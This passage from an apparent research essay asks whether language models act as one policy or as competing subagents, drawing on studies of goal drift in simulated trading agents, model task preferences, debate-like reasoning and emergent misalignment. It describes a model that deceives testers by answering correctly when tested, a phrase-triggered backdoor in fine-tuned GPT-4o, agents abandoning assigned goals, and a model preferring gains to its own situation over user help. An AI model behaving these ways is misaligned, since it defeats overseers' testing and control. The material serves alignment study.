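Hägele and colleagues didn't test what produces the variance, and internal conflict is only one possible cause. Suppose a random draw has a 2% chance at each step of sending a model down a different path. After 10 steps, 82% of runs are still on the original path, but after 100 steps only 13% are. A single noisy policy therefore becomes less consistent over long tasks even without internal conflict. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the overall figure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes, which is another reason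 not to attribute it to conflict.

Researchers could look for conflict in such data by checking whether the answers cluster. If a coding agent favoured speed in roughly half its runs and thoroughness in the other half, with few runs in between, that would suggest two competing tendencies. The evidence would be much stronger if both tendencies were detectable inside the network in every run, even when the agent's behaviour reflected only one.

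RobertM also complained that the study leaves out models that deceive their developers. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, replied that a deceptive model would show up as bias, because it would consistently produce an outcome nobody wanted. This is right as long as the deception affects the task being measured. A model that gave correct answers whenever it was tested would add nothing to either bias or variance.

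### Agents that inherit someone else's goal

In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents keep to a goal when they have reasons to abandon it. The agents traded stocks in a simulation. The system prompt set one goal, such as making a profit, and events in the simulation pushed the agent towards a competing one, such as cutting emissions. In some versions, the agent first had to pursue the competing goal for a while as a means to its own. All the agents drifted from their goal under pressure. They drifted more after pursuing the competing goal for longer, and less when the prompt stated that profit was their only goal.

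In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with models from 2024 and 2025. They scored drift from 0 (all the money in stocks that served the assigned goal) to 1 (all of it in stocks that served the other goal). Only GPT-4o-mini, the oldest and weakest model, drifted more than trivially over 30 steps of pressure.

The newer models did worse when they took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Each received the record of the run and continued for ten steps with the original instructions still in place. Several continued the drift. Models that reasoned before acting generally resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the assigned goal.

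Two further experiments changed the instructions. In one, the same model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers rewrote its system prompt to make it minimize emissions instead. In the other, they asked for profit in the system prompt and for low emissions in a user message straight afterwards.

| Model | Alone, under pressure | After GPT-4o-mini's drift | System prompt rewritten | System prompt against user |
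|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Kept its goal | Kept its goal | Took up the new goal | Followed the system prompt |
| Qwen3-235B | Kept its goal | Drifted | Stayed with the old goal | Usually followed the system prompt |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without extended reasoning | Kept its goal | Drifted | Took up the new goal | Followed the user |

When the researchers rewrote the prompt, the models almost always pursued one goal or the other completely, although they could easily have split their money between the two kinds of stock. This switching fits a central selector or strong mutual inhibition, but it also fits a single policy that infers from the text which goal applies and pursues it.

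Mixed results occurred in another version of the task, where the agent had to cut emissions first and return to profit once it passed a threshold. After a long record from GPT-4o-mini, most of the newer models recognized that the goal was now profit and put new money into profitable stocks, but they failed to sell the environmental stocks they already held. This looks like a blend of two goals, but it could equally be a habit of leaving existing holdings alone, which would need no second goal. The wording of the prompt also matters for some models. After taking over from GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini kept to its goal when the prompt stated that the whole budget included current holdings, but struggled without that statement.

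The table also suggests that these models resolve different kinds of conflict differently. Qwen3-235B usually put the system prompt ahead of the user but followed a misleading history. Gemini ignored 15 steps of its own history when the prompt changed, but gave way to a single user message. Both patterns are hard to explain if one component ranks all sources of guidance in a fixed order. A central selector could still produce them if it weighed each source differently depending on the situation, so the results count only against the simplest version of central selection.

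Inherited drift fits best with a single policy that continues the pattern in its input. Arike and colleagues had already found that pattern-matching was the main cause of drift. A record of another agent's mistakes influences an agent in the same way as its own earlier text. The strength of this effect depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put insured patients first despite pressure to treat the sickest, most of the newer models recovered after being given GPT-4o-mini's record. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue is less likely to cause confusion than managing a portfolio.

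### Whether preferences fit on one scale

A selector that compares everything in a common currency should produce preferences that fit on one scale. To study the preferences of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote 3,600 tasks, offered them to the model in pairs and asked it to complete the one it preferred. Anthropic then used the choices to give each task an Elo rating, as is done for chess players. The gap between two tasks' ratings predicts how often the model will choose one over the other. The formula for this prediction is a softmax over the two options, with the ratings expressed in different units.

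Ratings are evidence of a scale only if they predict individual choices well. If a model preferred thoroughness to speed, speed to thrift, and thrift to thoroughness, all three would get the same rating, which would wrongly predict that the model is indifferent between them. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues ran this kind of test in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They asked many language models to choose between pairs of possible events and fitted a single score to each event. The scores accounted for the choices better in more capable models, which also had fewer circular preferences.

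Rewording the question changed Mythos Preview's task rankings only moderately. Its usual ranking had a correlation of 0.73 to 0.89 with its rankings under most other wordings. The correlation fell to 0.48 when Anthropic asked which task would be most helpful. That is a different question, so the lower correlation doesn't mean the model was inconsistent. It does show that the tasks the model prefers can differ from those it considers most helpful, so preference and helpfulness could conflict.

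Anthropic also asked the model to choose between improvements to its own situation, such as a say in its training, and being useful to someone. When Anthropic repeated each question 30 times with different wordings and orders, the model departed from its majority answer only 8% of the time. The way Anthropic introduced the question had a larger effect. With a neutral introduction, the model chose the improvement over saving a user a few hours 59% of the time, compared with 83% when the question came from Anthropic's model welfare team.

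With the same introduction, it chose the improvement only 12% of the time when the alternative was sparing someone a minor harm. The odds are about 4.9 to 1 for the improvement over minor help, and 7.3 to 1 for avoiding minor harm over the improvement. If all three sit on one scale, the odds multiply to about 36 to 1, so the model should prefer avoiding minor harm to giving minor help about 97% of the time. Giving it that choice directly would be a rough test of the common scale.

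Some of these apparent trade-offs may involve little conflict. When Mythos 5.1 chose an improvement to its situation, it argued in 71% of those responses that the improvement would benefit users. Once Anthropic removed those responses, the model chose improvements only 13% of the time. So when a model appears to put its own interests ahead of helpfulness, it may instead be choosing between two views of what is helpful.

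Consistent preferences are weak evidence for a central selector, since joint training could produce them too. The effect of the introduction doesn't rule out a central selector, because the wording could change the saliences the selector receives.

### Reasoning that reads like a debate

Some models change position more usefully than Opus 4.6 did. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, published by Junsol Kim and colleagues in January 2026, analyzed the text that models such as DeepSeek-R1 write before they answer. This text contained more questions followed by answers, more shifts in perspective, and more objections that were later reconciled than text from models that hadn't been trained to reason at length. It often read like a conversation between people with different personalities and expertise.

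The conversational style seems to help. Base models trained with rewards for accuracy alone became more conversational. Strengthening a feature associated with surprise in conversation, as in "Oh!", roughly doubled one model's accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle.

The simplest explanation for the voices is a single policy that has learned to question its own work, although the paper's title makes them sound like subagents. The same weights produce every voice, and the voices take turns. An objection influences the answer because it becomes part of the text that the model reads next, which doesn't require a separate critic inside the network. In thrashing, the same kind of checking finds the error, but the correction fails to change what the model writes next.

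Researchers could look for a more independent subagent by removing one voice from the text and letting the model continue. If that voice's objection returned, it would be only weak evidence of a subagent, because the problem itself might have prompted the objection again. A subagent should keep pursuing the same outcome across problems that call for different objections, and change its arguments when another voice blocks them. Kim and colleagues' results don't establish that any voice does this.

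### Narrow training with broad effects

Debate-like reasoning makes a model look like many agents, but other research makes it look as if a single setting controls much of its behaviour. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without telling the user. The model then behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code, which they called emergent misalignment. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers, such as praise for AI control over humans, about 20% of the time, while the original model never did.

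In a control experiment, the training examples contained the same insecure code, but the users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. That model didn't become broadly misaligned, so the code alone wasn't enough to cause the change. In another version, the training examples contained insecure code only when the prompt included a particular phrase, and the trained model misbehaved mainly when the phrase appeared in the prompt. The training seems to have changed what kind of assistant the model portrays, and the phrase could switch that portrayal on.

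Later studies found internal signals that fit this description. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI identified a "toxic persona" feature that became more active in misaligned models. Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and suppressing it made a misaligned model behave better. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues extracted a direction from the activations of one misaligned model and used it to suppress misbehaviour in others trained on different harmful data. They also trained a version with only nine very small added components. Six of these contributed to misalignment in general, and two contributed mainly to misalignment on the subject of the training data.

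Disabling one small part of the network therefore changes many unrelated choices, as we would expect if a central selector made them. Among the behaviours of whole models, this is the closest match to that prediction. But these experiments don't show that the shared direction compares options. It may work more like dopamine in the simplified basal ganglia formula, which affects every competition between actions without favouring any particular one. Marks and colleagues' theory that training refines one character out of many explains the result in a similar way, since a change of character would affect advice about code, medicine and money at once.

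The change was also incomplete, since about four in five answers to the selected questions were still not misaligned. Training had changed how likely each kind of reply was, but both remained possible. A single policy with altered probabilities explains this well. To test whether the shared direction also selects between options, researchers could suppress it while the model chooses between two harmless ones, such as two sound ways to repair a program. Suppressing it should affect that choice if it is a selector, but have almost no effect if it only sets good or bad character.
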